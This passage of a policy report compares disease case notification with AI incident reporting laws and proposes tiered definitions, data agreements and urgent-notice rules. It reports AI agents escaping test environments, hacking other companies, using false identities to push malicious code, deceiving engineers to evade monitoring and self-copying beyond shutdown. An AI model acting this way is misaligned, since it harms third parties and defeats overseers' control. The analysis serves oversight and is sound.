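Catastrophic harm is slightly harder to rule out. The agents carried out a cyberattack, which is one of the listed acts, apparently without meaningful human oversight. But there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion. On the natural reading, a report was not required, and it was arguably required only if smaller harms count.

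The deception provision gives the best argument for a report. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls by leaving the test environment, and an unsupervised attack on another company is good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. It is less clear that they used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Hiding their activity from the company's monitoring would be deception, but exploiting a software flaw to get out isn't obviously deceptive. OpenAI could also point out that the agents were in a test, but that defence looks weak because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a capability test doesn't necessarily have that purpose.

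A report was therefore arguably required, but not plainly so, and OpenAI would have had a respectable legal defence for not filing one. If it did file, the public may never know, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. But a lawsuit four months later doesn't replace an incident report. If lawyers can argue about whether the definition covers this case, it is too narrow to support an early warning system.

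### The proposal to cover loss of control

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters. The agencies' November report recommended extending the disclosure rules to loss-of-control events. The Los Angeles Times gives the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of such an event.

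Deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the existing provision would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but the act doesn't define loss of control. A developer might have to report every time a model ignored an instruction, or might decide that it had never lost control because it could still have cut the power.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition works well for emergency planning but would be hard to use for counting incidents, because two engineers could look at the same logs and disagree about whether the oversight was adequate or the consequences potentially catastrophic.

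On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more practical, voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the guidance doesn't treat that as mainly a control incident.

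An event can qualify even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion almost certainly would. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A state that adopted this wording would have a definition that federal officials already use, although no developer has to follow the guidance.

The wording matters more because California may also make loss of control grounds for halting a model. The November report also proposes letting officials do so if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. A developer that thought an early report might lead directly to a shutdown would have a strong reason to delay it. The state needs a low threshold for reports and a much higher one for shutdown orders, and a tiered definition could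 provide both.

### An illustrative three-tier definition

The following draft is an illustration and not a proposal by any agency. It uses the federal idea of an uninstructed action and the same three types of criteria as the mumps definition:

- **Behaviour** (in place of symptoms): a frontier model takes a significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and in doing so leaves its assigned task or gets around a control.
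- **Records** (in place of laboratory tests): logs or network data show what the model did and what instructions it had.
- **Link** (in place of contact with a patient): the same model, or another model in the same technical set-up, has already caused a confirmed incident.

| Tier | What it takes | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Someone inside or outside the company describes behaviour that seems to fit, and no ordinary explanation is obvious | Early warning; a victim or employee can start the record without access to the logs | Many false alarms from software faults and badly configured tests |
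| Probable | The behaviour clearly occurred, and there are either partial records or a link | Officials can connect incidents at different companies before anyone has finished investigating | More room for judgement; a mistaken link could blame the wrong model |
| Confirmed | The behaviour clearly occurred, and someone outside the team that ran the model has checked full records | A count that states can compare and add up | Slow, and dependent on logs that the developer may not have kept or the model may have altered |

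The draft leaves harm out of the criteria. Each incident report would record it separately, on a scale from no effect outside the company to deaths, so that an official could pick out the worst incidents without excluding the harmless ones. Totals would need to include both probable and confirmed incidents, as CDC's did for COVID-19. Otherwise a developer could lower its total by keeping poor logs.

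In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

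If the same thing happened in California, the current law probably wouldn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the known deception was aimed at an outsider, not at the model's developer. Under the draft definition, it would be a confirmed incident with no recorded harm, assuming someone outside the testing team had checked the logs.

It is less obvious whether the state should count one incident, 10 or 19. Disease surveillance rarely has this problem, because a case is one person with one condition. For AI, the most workable approach is probably to count each test or deployment as one incident and record the number of runs and actions within it. Otherwise, a developer that repeated a faulty test a thousand times would appear to have had a thousand incidents.

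The reports would also need more detail than the four items California asks for now. The Eurasia Review article suggests recording the agent's assignment, which boundary it crossed, what evidence exists, how the operator contained it and what effects followed. Those five items would give an official most of the information needed to choose a tier under the draft. CDC enforces its own minimum with software that rejects any case notification missing one of 12 core items.

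People would still disagree about what counts as "significant". Developers run many tests, and a model that tries a blocked web address once has technically exceeded its limits. If every such attempt counted as a suspected incident, the state office could receive more reports than it could read. Published examples of what does and doesn't count would help, and the office could start with actions that reach a system outside the developer's control, or that disable or evade monitoring.

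### Counting without a laboratory test

A more basic objection is that AI incidents are too unlike diseases to have case definitions at all. The measles virus is much the same in every patient, and a laboratory can detect it. An AI model may depart from its task because of a flaw in training, a badly written instruction or a gap in a test environment, and no test distinguishes loss of control from an ordinary software fault. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticising a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control.

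Some incidents may not be the fault of any single system. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that European reporting guidelines wrongly assume each incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination.

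But health departments count several conditions without a test for the cause. Tetanus is nationally notifiable, and its definition has no laboratory criteria. A doctor diagnoses it from muscle stiffness and spasms when no other illness is more likely, and a living patient's case can be classified no higher than "probable". In 1982 CDC defined AIDS by patients' unusual illnesses, before anyone had identified HIV. The vaping definition also relied on ruling out other explanations. An AI definition can likewise require investigators to rule out human instructions, an attack and an ordinary fault.

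This answers the objection about tests and most of the objection about causes. Officials can count events that look alike before they know why they happen, and the count can help them find out. But the draft definition would miss the German fuel price episode, because no single algorithm had to leave its task or evade a control. Harm that arises only from interactions between systems probably needs a separate definition, based on what happened to the market or network as a whole.

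AI systems also change faster than tetanus, whose spasms doctors have recognised for centuries. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may fail in ways that no one has described. An AI definition would need frequent revision, and each revision would make it harder to compare one year with the next. CDC warns that a new case definition can change the number of reported cases even if the true number has not changed. When CDC widened its definition of AIDS in 1993, reported cases more than doubled in a year.

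California should expect something similar if it extends reporting to loss of control. Reports would rise even if the models behaved as before, and journalists would probably describe a surge in AI incidents. Cal OES could prevent some confusion by marking which reports would also have met the old definition and publishing totals under both definitions for the first few years.

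## Passing reports from state to federal government

Once a health department classifies a case, it can send CDC a record of it. Over the years, CDC and the states have worked out what the record contains, which personal details the state removes, and what CDC may do with the data. The AI laws allow a state office to send a report to the federal government but specify almost nothing else.

### What CDC receives

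Every case notification uses the same core set of items, which covers the name of the condition and some demographic, epidemiological and administrative facts. CDC's software requires 12 of these items, and the rest are optional because a state may not have collected them, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2025). States can add laboratory results, vaccination history and answers to disease-specific questions, and CDC has sets of these questions for more than 56 diseases.

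States send most notifications as messages in HL7 (Health Level Seven), a family of standards for exchanging medical data between computers. Each line of a message holds one type of information, and codes replace free text wherever possible. A measles notification carries the condition code 10140, for example, and most other facts appear as a code for the question followed by a code for the answer. CDC's computers can then read a record from Texas without anyone at CDC knowing how Texas labels the columns in its database. A state can test its messages on a CDC service first, and an online portal shows it which data arrived and what errors they contained.

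The standard format saves a lot of work once it is running. CDC estimates that automated notification takes a state about 20 minutes a week. Ten states also send some data by other methods, which takes them about two hours a week. For emergencies, CDC has a shorter list of "minimal data necessary," and its *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* includes supporting the list's use in every emergency response.

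AI incident reports don't need anything this elaborate yet. A federal office that receives a few dozen reports a year can read them, and a developer's "short and plain statement" wouldn't fit into codes. A few fixed fields would be enough, such as the developer, the model, the date, the tier of certainty and an incident number.

The states would want a say in those fields, because a federal recipient of AI reports could change its form for reasons that have little to do with incidents. In 2025, for example, CDC proposed to revise or delete questions in the disease format, including one that applies to every condition and eleven about mpox, to comply with a presidential order on sex and gender.

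### Which details the state removes

The health department replaces the patient's name and street address with its own record number, so that CDC can ask about the case without knowing who the patient is. The report can still include the date of birth, date of diagnosis and county, and CDC acknowledges that someone could combine these with other information to identify a patient. This would be fairly easy if the patient had the only measles case in a rural county.

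The federal health privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most doctors, hospitals and insurers. It allows them to give a patient's details to a public health authority without the patient's consent if the law authorises that authority to collect such information to control disease. The rule therefore allows the case report to the state.

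The rule often doesn't apply to the notification that follows, because a health department that only does surveillance is neither a health care provider nor an insurer. If the rule does cover a department, perhaps because it also runs clinics, the same permission applies, since CDC is a public health authority too. CDC describes notifications as "de-identified", but a record with a date of birth and a county would fail HIPAA's standard checklist for de-identified data. The transfer is lawful because it serves public health, whether or not the patient is anonymous.

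State law therefore decides most of what a department may send. Many states allow but do not require their departments to share data with CDC, and some forbid them to send identifiable records. CDC's (2020) agreement on COVID-19 vaccination data let states with such a ban send redacted records if they supplied legal documentation of it.

Redaction made it hard to tell when one person had been vaccinated in two states. CDC addressed this with privacy-preserving record linkage, in which software turns details such as a name and date of birth into a scrambled code. The same details produce the same code in both states, and the code alone doesn't reveal who the person is. A federal office would have a similar problem recognizing one AI incident reported in three states, but the solution would be much easier because the developer could put the same incident number on all three reports.

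### What a data use agreement settles

A data use agreement is a standing written agreement on what data one agency sends another and what the recipient may do with it. CDC's template for COVID-19 vaccination data, the *Jurisdiction Immunization and Vaccine Administration Data Agreement*, lists the data needed to monitor how many people were being vaccinated. It also says who inside CDC, its parent department and elsewhere may see, display or share the data. Stating the purpose helps a state object later if an official wants the records for something else.

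The terms for changing a data-sharing agreement deserve as much attention as the list of data it covers. CDC assured states in its *COVID 19 DUA FAQs* (2020) that it could not change the data elements without notifying them, letting them comment, and getting their agreement. An addendum that CDC (2022) signed with the US Virgin Islands is looser, since updates to its appendices take effect when issued. Either side can end that addendum with 90 days' written notice. Ending an agreement stops new data but doesn't retrieve data already sent, so the agreement should also specify whether the recipient keeps or destroys that data.

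Health departments encrypt case notifications, and CDC stores them under federal information security rules. CDC's public databases provide only summary statistics, and its main query system hides results that might identify someone. CDC also planned to show unpublished data to outside partners, such as health departments, on at least three projects in 2026 so they could review or help develop the results.

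Limits on onward sharing are the hardest terms to enforce. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the federal government moved to give immigration enforcement officials Medicaid data from the states, after assuring states and patients that it would not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) found that sharing basic details, such as addresses, phone numbers and immigration status, was "clearly authorized by statute".

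Medicaid is a jointly funded insurance programme, and its records are not case notifications, but states still have good reason to question how far they can rely on a federal assurance. A data use agreement can't override a federal statute that entitles another agency to the data.

### Negotiating during the mpox outbreak

The first American case in the 2022 mpox outbreak dates from May 18, according to *Federal Mpox Response*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, testified to a Senate committee 17 weeks later, on September 14. *Stopping the Spread of Monkeypox*, her written testimony, called the outbreak unprecedented (Walensky, 2022). She told one senator that CDC had by then negotiated 61 data use agreements and that "it should not be this hard" (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy Discusses Data Challenges Communication Practices to Combat Monkeypox*).

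She still didn't know how many people were in hospital with mpox, and CDC couldn't link vaccination records to laboratory results. The agency had demographic data for 27% of tests, 47% of cases and 91% of vaccinations, and she credited the agreements for the vaccination figure.

The agreements were probably not the only cause. A nurse giving a vaccine can ask the patient's age and ethnicity, while a laboratory may receive only a labelled tube. CDC also used funding to get the data, and its *Mpox Funding* lists prompt reporting of vaccinations as a requirement for every state, New York City and Philadelphia. Walensky gave no figure for the days lost to negotiation, so it is unclear how much faster the response would have been with agreements already in place. But CDC negotiated dozens of them during the emergency, and after four months it still lacked basic facts about the outbreak.

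### One core agreement

In December 2023 CDC introduced a Core Data Use Agreement to replace the many separate ones. Its common provisions, such as those on confidentiality, security and routine uses, apply to all the main types of data. Addenda cover each type of data and can include a state's own legal restrictions. For example, a state that can't send identifiable vaccination records could sign the common provisions and put that restriction in an addendum.

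CDC hoped that 15% of jurisdictions, or nine of the 60 that send case notifications, would sign the common provisions by December 2024. CDC's *PHDS Progress Highlights*, an update on its data strategy for 2025–26, counts seven that have signed. The target for 2026 is ten health departments.

Meanwhile, separate agreements are still in use. CDC's *Information Exchange Agreement* (2026) with the US Virgin Islands covers a link between the territory's immunisation records and a single CDC vaccine system. It requires the data to follow specifications in any related grant or data use agreement, so one connection can involve two or more documents.

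Take-up has been slow, but all 60 jurisdictions send case notifications whether or not they have signed an agreement. That gives states less reason to hurry, and those that worry about onward sharing have a reason to wait. AI reporting has no such routine, but it involves only three states so far. One set of common provisions with three short addenda should be far easier to negotiate than 61 agreements.

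### What the AI laws allow

Each of the three AI laws has a transmission clause, which lets the state office pass reports to other governments. Under the Illinois act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, the Attorney General or the state's emergency management and homeland security agency "may transmit reports of critical safety incidents" to recipients that include "the federal government". The table compares this clause with California's, as given by Counsel Stack, and New York's, from the New York State Senate.

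| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Attorney General or Cal OES | The office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General or the emergency management agency |
| To whom | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| What they may send | Incident reports; protected reports from employees who manage catastrophic risk | Incident reports; summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Incident reports |
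| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security | Must "strongly consider" | May consider | Must "strongly consider" |
| Listed reasons to send | None | Severity, continuing risk, legal obligations, need to coordinate, available information | None |

All three clauses leave the decision to the state, as with case notification. The California and Illinois clauses direct officials to consider carefully the dangers of sending a report but don't mention the danger of withholding it. A cautious official at Cal OES could therefore justify withholding almost any report. New York's list is more balanced, and an official there can cite the statute to support sending a report about a severe, continuing incident.

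The California and Illinois clauses don't mention other states. New York's clause would let it send a report to Cal OES, but Cal OES has no equally clear permission to send its own reports to New York. A federal recipient may therefore be the only office that could easily compare all three states' reports on the same incident.

None of the clauses requires an agreement before a state sends reports to the federal government. New York and Illinois will have no mandatory reports to send until their laws take effect. California could already send reports without the public hearing of it, because its act doesn't require anyone to announce the transfer and exempts the reports from the public records law. A written agreement with a federal agency would probably be easier to discover, since the exemption doesn't cover agreements.

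### Why the developer's name has to stay in

Removing a measles patient's name from a report protects the patient because the report could be about any of millions of people, but removing an AI developer's name would do little to hide which company was involved. If there were only the two frontier developers that the Institute for Law & AI counted in January 2026, a reader who knew nothing else about an incident would have an even chance of guessing which was responsible. Even if there were several more, a date and a short description would often be enough to identify the company.

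Removing the name would also make the report much less useful. CDC can usually do without the patient's name because the health department is already tracing contacts and arranging care. Cal OES has no comparable duty to investigate, so federal responders may have to handle more of the response themselves. They would need to know whom to call for the logs, which model to look for in other networks and which customers to warn.

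A drawback of passing on named reports is that developers will write more guardedly if they expect federal officials to read them, and a report of four short items is easy to keep vague. But the developer has already had to identify itself to the state, so removing its name before forwarding the report would do little to encourage candour unless the developer trusted the removal to work. Limiting who receives the named report and what they may do with it seems a better solution.

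Employees are a better match for the patient in disease surveillance. California may send the federal government protected reports from staff who manage catastrophic risk, and responders rarely need to know who wrote them. But removing the name may not be enough to hide the author, just as a date of birth and a county can identify a patient without a name. If only four people knew about a failed test, describing it could reveal to the company who wrote the report. Cal OES would have to check the text as well as the signature, and perhaps ask the employee before sending the report.

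### Confidentiality after the transfer

All three states exempt incident reports from their own public records laws. New York's act adds that a report remains exempt from the state's law after the office sends it to another government body. That can protect a copy held by another New York agency, but a state legislature can't decide what a federal agency must disclose. Anyone can request the federal copy under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release it unless one of its nine exemptions applies.

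FOIA Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, looks the most promising. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is required, so the safest course is for the federal agency to give one in writing before the first report arrives.

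In an older case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold reports rather like these. They described safety problems at nuclear power plants, and an industry body had provided them voluntarily on condition that the commission did not publish them. The comparison is inexact because state law compels developers to file AI incident reports, but the Supreme Court's later test doesn't depend on whether the owner volunteered the information.

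The weak point is the word "commercial". In 2023 the same appeals court ruled, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, that information must be commercial in its own right, and isn't commercial just because disclosing it could damage a company's business. Details of how a developer trains and monitors its models would probably qualify, but a sentence saying that a model deceived its developer might not, even though the company would most like to keep that private.

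The other exemptions fit particular cases:

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified information. It might protect a report that describes how a model helped with a weapon, but classification would make it harder to share federal findings with Cal OES.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another federal statute protects. California's law doesn't count. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 might, if someone voluntarily gives the report to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection. It is unclear whether an incident inside an AI company would concern "critical infrastructure".
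- **Exemption 6** covers personal privacy and could protect the names of employees and victims.
- **Exemption 7** covers some records compiled for law enforcement, including information that would reveal a confidential source, and a state agency can be such a source. A recipient that only gives technical help would struggle to use it.

A promise of secrecy doesn't let an agency withhold a record under FOIA if no exemption applies. Even when an exemption does apply, an agency has generally had to show since 2016 that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing the record. FOIA doesn't allow an agency to withhold information from Congress.

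This uncertainty is less of a problem for CDC because patients' names normally stay with the state. CDC says it will not disclose private information from the national system unless the law requires it to. It has not obtained an "assurance of confidentiality" for the system, a formal protection under the Public Health Service Act that restricts the use and release of identifiable data. Because AI reports have to include the developer's name when states pass them on, similar protection in a federal statute would matter more for them than for measles reports. Congress could provide it by exempting state AI incident reports from FOIA, but that would make it harder for the public to see how federal officials handled them.

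### A standing agreement for Cal OES

The draft below illustrates what Cal OES and a federal recipient could sign under existing California law. It does not specify which federal body would be the recipient.

| Term | Cal OES and the federal recipient | Disease term it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting, assessing and responding to AI incidents | Monitoring vaccine uptake, in the COVID-19 template |
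| Legal authority | California's transmission clause, and whatever federal law lets the recipient accept and use reports | The Public Health Service Act sections that CDC cites in its vaccination agreement |
| Contents | California's four items, developer's name and contact, model, tier of certainty; logs if available | Twelve required items, with the rest optional |
| Names | Keep the developer's; remove those of employees and users unless a responder needs them | Health departments remove most identifiers |
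| Matching | One incident number, which the developer also gives New York and Illinois | Codes for linking one person's records across states |
| Permitted uses | Technical analysis, warnings, containment and help to victims | Data uses described in the vaccination agreement |
| Onward sharing | Only with listed offices; others need Cal OES's consent unless federal law requires disclosure | List of parties who may see or share vaccination data |
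| Publication | Combined figures only, after Cal OES has seen them; no figure that points to one developer | Summary statistics, with identifying results hidden |
| Security | Encryption, a short list of readers and a record of who opened each report | Encrypted notifications and federal security controls |
| Records requests | Written assurance of privacy; the recipient warns Cal OES and the developer before any release | CDC's statement that it discloses private data only under legal compulsion |
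| Changes | Both sides must agree in writing | CDC's 2020 assurance on data elements |
| Ending | 90 days' notice; limits continue to apply to reports already sent | Notice period in the Virgin Islands addendum |

The rule on publication would leave very little to publish at first. If four developers reported six incidents in a year, almost any breakdown by type or month would point to a particular developer. The recipient might have to release only a national total and wait several years before giving more detail.

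Suppose the California company from the earlier example reports that its model has been deceiving engineers to get around their monitoring, and explains which monitoring tool failed and how. Cal OES must strongly consider the trade secret and cybersecurity risks, and that explanation would help anyone trying to defeat the same tool. Cal OES could send the basic facts to everyone on the list of readers and the explanation only to the two or three people who would analyse it.

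The agreement would save time because Cal OES would have weighed the general risks before an incident. Its officials would still need to review each report, since the act requires them to consider the risks "when transmitting reports". But they would already know who at the federal agency could be trusted with the report, and would only have to check it for unusual dangers.

A month later, a federal purchasing office hears about the incident and asks to see the file before buying the model. Purchasing isn't a permitted use, so the recipient has to ask Cal OES for permission to share the file, and Cal OES can refuse. If a journalist makes a FOIA request for the same file, Cal OES can object and the company can go to court, but neither has a veto. A judge could order the description released despite the agreement if the judge decided it wasn't commercial information.

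The state Attorney General would also need to sign, because California's act gives that office its own power to transmit reports. Otherwise the same report could reach the federal government twice, once with limits on its use and once without.

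## Urgent notification and response

Most case notifications can wait for a health department's next scheduled transmission to CDC. For a few dangerous diseases, the department calls CDC before sending the record, and CDC keeps staff on duty to answer. The AI laws also treat emergencies separately, but they do not specify whom the developer should call or what happens next.

### Three tiers of urgency

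CDC and CSTE assign every nationally notifiable condition to a tier based on how soon CDC wants to hear about it. The table follows the protocol that CSTE approved in June 2025 and CDC began using on January 1, 2026 (CDC, 2026).

| Tier | Deadline and channel | Electronic record | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Telephone CDC's Emergency Operations Center within 4 hours | By the next business day | Smallpox; most botulism from food; plague, if someone may have released it deliberately |
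| Urgent | Telephone the same number within 24 hours | In the next scheduled transmission | Measles; mpox; human rabies |
| Routine | No call | In the next reporting cycle | Mumps; Lyme disease; tetanus |

The countdown starts when a case meets the criteria for notification, which may be days after the patient first saw a doctor. The calls, like other case notifications, are voluntary, so a state that misses the 4-hour deadline breaks no federal reporting law. The guidance isn't entirely consistent, because CDC's measles chapter specifies an e-mail within 24 hours where the protocol specifies a call. The system is at least stable, since CDC (2016) listed the same two deadlines and telephone number.

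Some diseases appear in more than one tier, because urgency depends on the circumstances as well as the disease. Anthrax from an unknown source must be reported by telephone within 4 hours, but a case in a farm worker who caught it from an animal and is responding to treatment falls in the 24-hour tier. Plague is reported routinely if nobody suspects it is deliberate. An AI protocol could work the same way. An agent still active in another company's network would require a call within hours, while an intrusion that ended a month ago and is understood could go in a routine report.

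The protocol also specifies how sure a state should be before it calls. The state waits for confirmation of a measles case, but it calls about foodborne botulism before anyone has classified the case, because the contaminated food may still be on sale and patients need early treatment.

### What happens after the call

The Emergency Operations Center in Atlanta has staff on duty day and night. A duty officer takes the basic facts and connects the caller with a specialist in the disease. For botulism, the specialist can discuss the patient's symptoms and arrange for CDC to ship antitoxin, which few hospitals have reason to stock. This help probably does as much as the protocol to make states call promptly.

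The specialist also advises on which samples to take and which laboratory should test them. Many state laboratories can test for dangerous agents such as anthrax, and CDC's laboratories confirm the result or run tests that the state can't. The health department can start responding on suspicion, for example by tracing contacts, before the result arrives.

If the state needs more people, it can invite CDC to send field investigators. These often include officers of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, CDC's training programme for outbreak investigators. They interview patients, search hospital records and look for the source, while the state normally stays in charge.

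CDC sends warnings through two networks. The Health Alert Network carries advice to health departments and clinicians, and the Epidemic Information Exchange lets public health officials share early information with each other. A doctor in Ohio can then look for a disease that has so far appeared only in Texas.

### Ebola in Dallas, 2014

A man who had recently arrived from Liberia went to a Dallas hospital with a fever on September 25, 2014. The hospital sent him home with antibiotics. He returned by ambulance on September 28, and this time the staff suspected Ebola and alerted public health officials.

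On September 30, the state laboratory in Austin and CDC's laboratory found the virus. CDC sent a team to Dallas that day, and on October 2 it used the Health Alert Network to remind clinicians to ask feverish patients about travel. Texas officials, acting under state law, ordered the patient's household to stay home.

The patient died on October 8. Two nurses who had cared for him then tested positive, and both recovered. One had flown from Cleveland to Dallas on October 13 after telling CDC that she had a slightly raised temperature, and nobody had told her not to fly. The last contacts completed their monitoring on November 7.

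Under today's protocol, a suspected case of Ebola with no sign of deliberate release belongs in the 24-hour tier, so Texas would call CDC by September 29. By then, the hospital had already lost three days because it didn't recognise the disease on the first visit. Even a good urgent tier can speed up the response only after someone recognises the case. CDC's advice also failed at one point, even though the agency had known about the outbreak for two weeks.

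### Notice to other countries

The International Health Regulations, administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), provide for warnings between countries. A state health department tells CDC about an event, and CDC assesses whether its effect on health is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the regulations require notice.

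According to CDC, a WHO member has 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to report it. CDC passes its assessment to the operations centre of its parent department, Health and Human Services, which is responsible for telling WHO.

The United States rejected the most recent amendments to the regulations in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. It is unclear whether the earlier version still binds the country, since the regulations apply automatically only to WHO members. The federal government can still warn WHO about an outbreak, but other countries would be unwise to assume it is legally required to do so.

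AI incidents also cross borders, but there is less of a procedure for reporting them. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, waited a month, and then e-mailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A list of duty officers in other governments would have given OpenAI a direct contact, but it would not have prevented the delay.

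### The 24-hour duty in the AI laws

When an incident puts lives in imminent danger, California and New York require the developer to warn an authority within 24 hours but let the developer choose which one based on the kind of incident.

The flexibility has some value. If a model is about to shut down a city's water pumps, the developer should call that city's emergency services before a state office. But in the first hours of an incident, the developer may not know its nature. A company in San Francisco whose agent has disabled computers in Chicago could plausibly call the police in either city, the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency or Cal OES.

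Lawyers have also described the Illinois duty differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) presents it as a shorter deadline for the ordinary report, which goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes a disclosure to the appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency. A developer's lawyer would be prudent to file the report by the shorter deadline and also notify the appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency.

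The duty also starts late, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so under that provision the emergency warning can come only after someone is hurt. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites California officials applying the law as saying that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't reach the threshold for even an ordinary report, though the law's text left room for argument.

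Cal OES and New York's office must review the reports they receive. Neither law sets a deadline for the review or requires the office to do anything afterwards, such as warn possible victims or call a federal agency. An official could judge a report serious on a Friday and leave it until Monday without breaking either law.

The White House has begun to build its own reporting channel. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that in October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called incident disclosure a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force then assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day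 clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's 120-day period began on October 15, when it adopted its charter, and ends on February 12, 2027.

Michael was still discussing progress on national reporting standards on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In early December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for internal controls and outside auditors. As summarised in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House statement lists no telephone number or office for urgent incidents.

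### Which federal agency would respond

Developers already have some federal guidance on where to send information. Under the voluntary practices published in October, developers should first meet their legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. They can then share AI-specific details with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency's (NSA) Super Intelligence Security Center.

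That advice covers who should receive information, but whoever receives a report isn't necessarily responsible for responding. The table matches four types of incident with the agencies best placed to help.

| Incident | Federal responders with relevant powers or skills | Where no agency clearly owns the response |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into other networks | FBI to investigate; CISA to help victims and warn others; CAISSI and NSA to analyse the model | Stopping the model if it is still running |
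| Help with a biological weapon | FBI to find the people involved; CDC to help states if anyone falls ill; CAISSI to test the model | Deciding whether the model is safe to keep in use, and checking whom else it helped |
| Stolen model weights | FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division; NSA if a foreign government is involved | Finding and disabling every copy |
| Loss of control | CAISSI and NSA for technical analysis; CISA if other systems are at risk | The whole response, unless a crime or cyberattack gives another agency a way in |

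The agencies are best prepared for AI incidents that resemble something they already handle. The FBI investigates computer break-ins whether or not an AI model is involved, although prosecution could be difficult. As Fischer and Presta point out, the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and it is hard to say whose intention counts when an AI agent acts without instructions. A suspected biological release is covered better, because several of the diseases it could cause are already in CDC's 4-hour tier. But if a model has only given advice, there are no cases for CDC to count.

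The Justice Department set up an AI task force in October to coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse the technology. The task force asks prosecutors to notify it when an investigation begins and before they bring charges, but they can skip this in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The exception makes sense for coordinating prosecutions, where giving notice could slow prosecutors down. Under CDC's arrangement, an emergency is instead the reason to call.

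CAISSI has the most relevant expertise for loss of control but would struggle to run a 24-hour duty desk. It has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, and probably five or six after leave and illness. CAISSI could afford that, but it would also need engineers on call.

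### A runaway model and a hospital

Suppose all three state laws are in force. At 9 a.m. on a Monday (hour 0), engineers at a California developer find that an agent has copied itself to servers outside the company, and they can't shut it down. At hour 6 a hospital's network fails. At hour 10 a patient is injured because the staff can't see which drugs she has already had. At hour 12 the hospital tells the developer about the injury, and the logs show that the agent had been in the hospital's systems.

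The developer now has good reason to believe that it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt as a result. Other patients are still in danger, so the 24-hour duty applies as well. The table shows the latest time for each notice, treating a day as 24 hours and assuming that "discovery" also happens at hour 12.

| Notice | Clock starts | Latest hour | Day and time |
|---|---|---|---|
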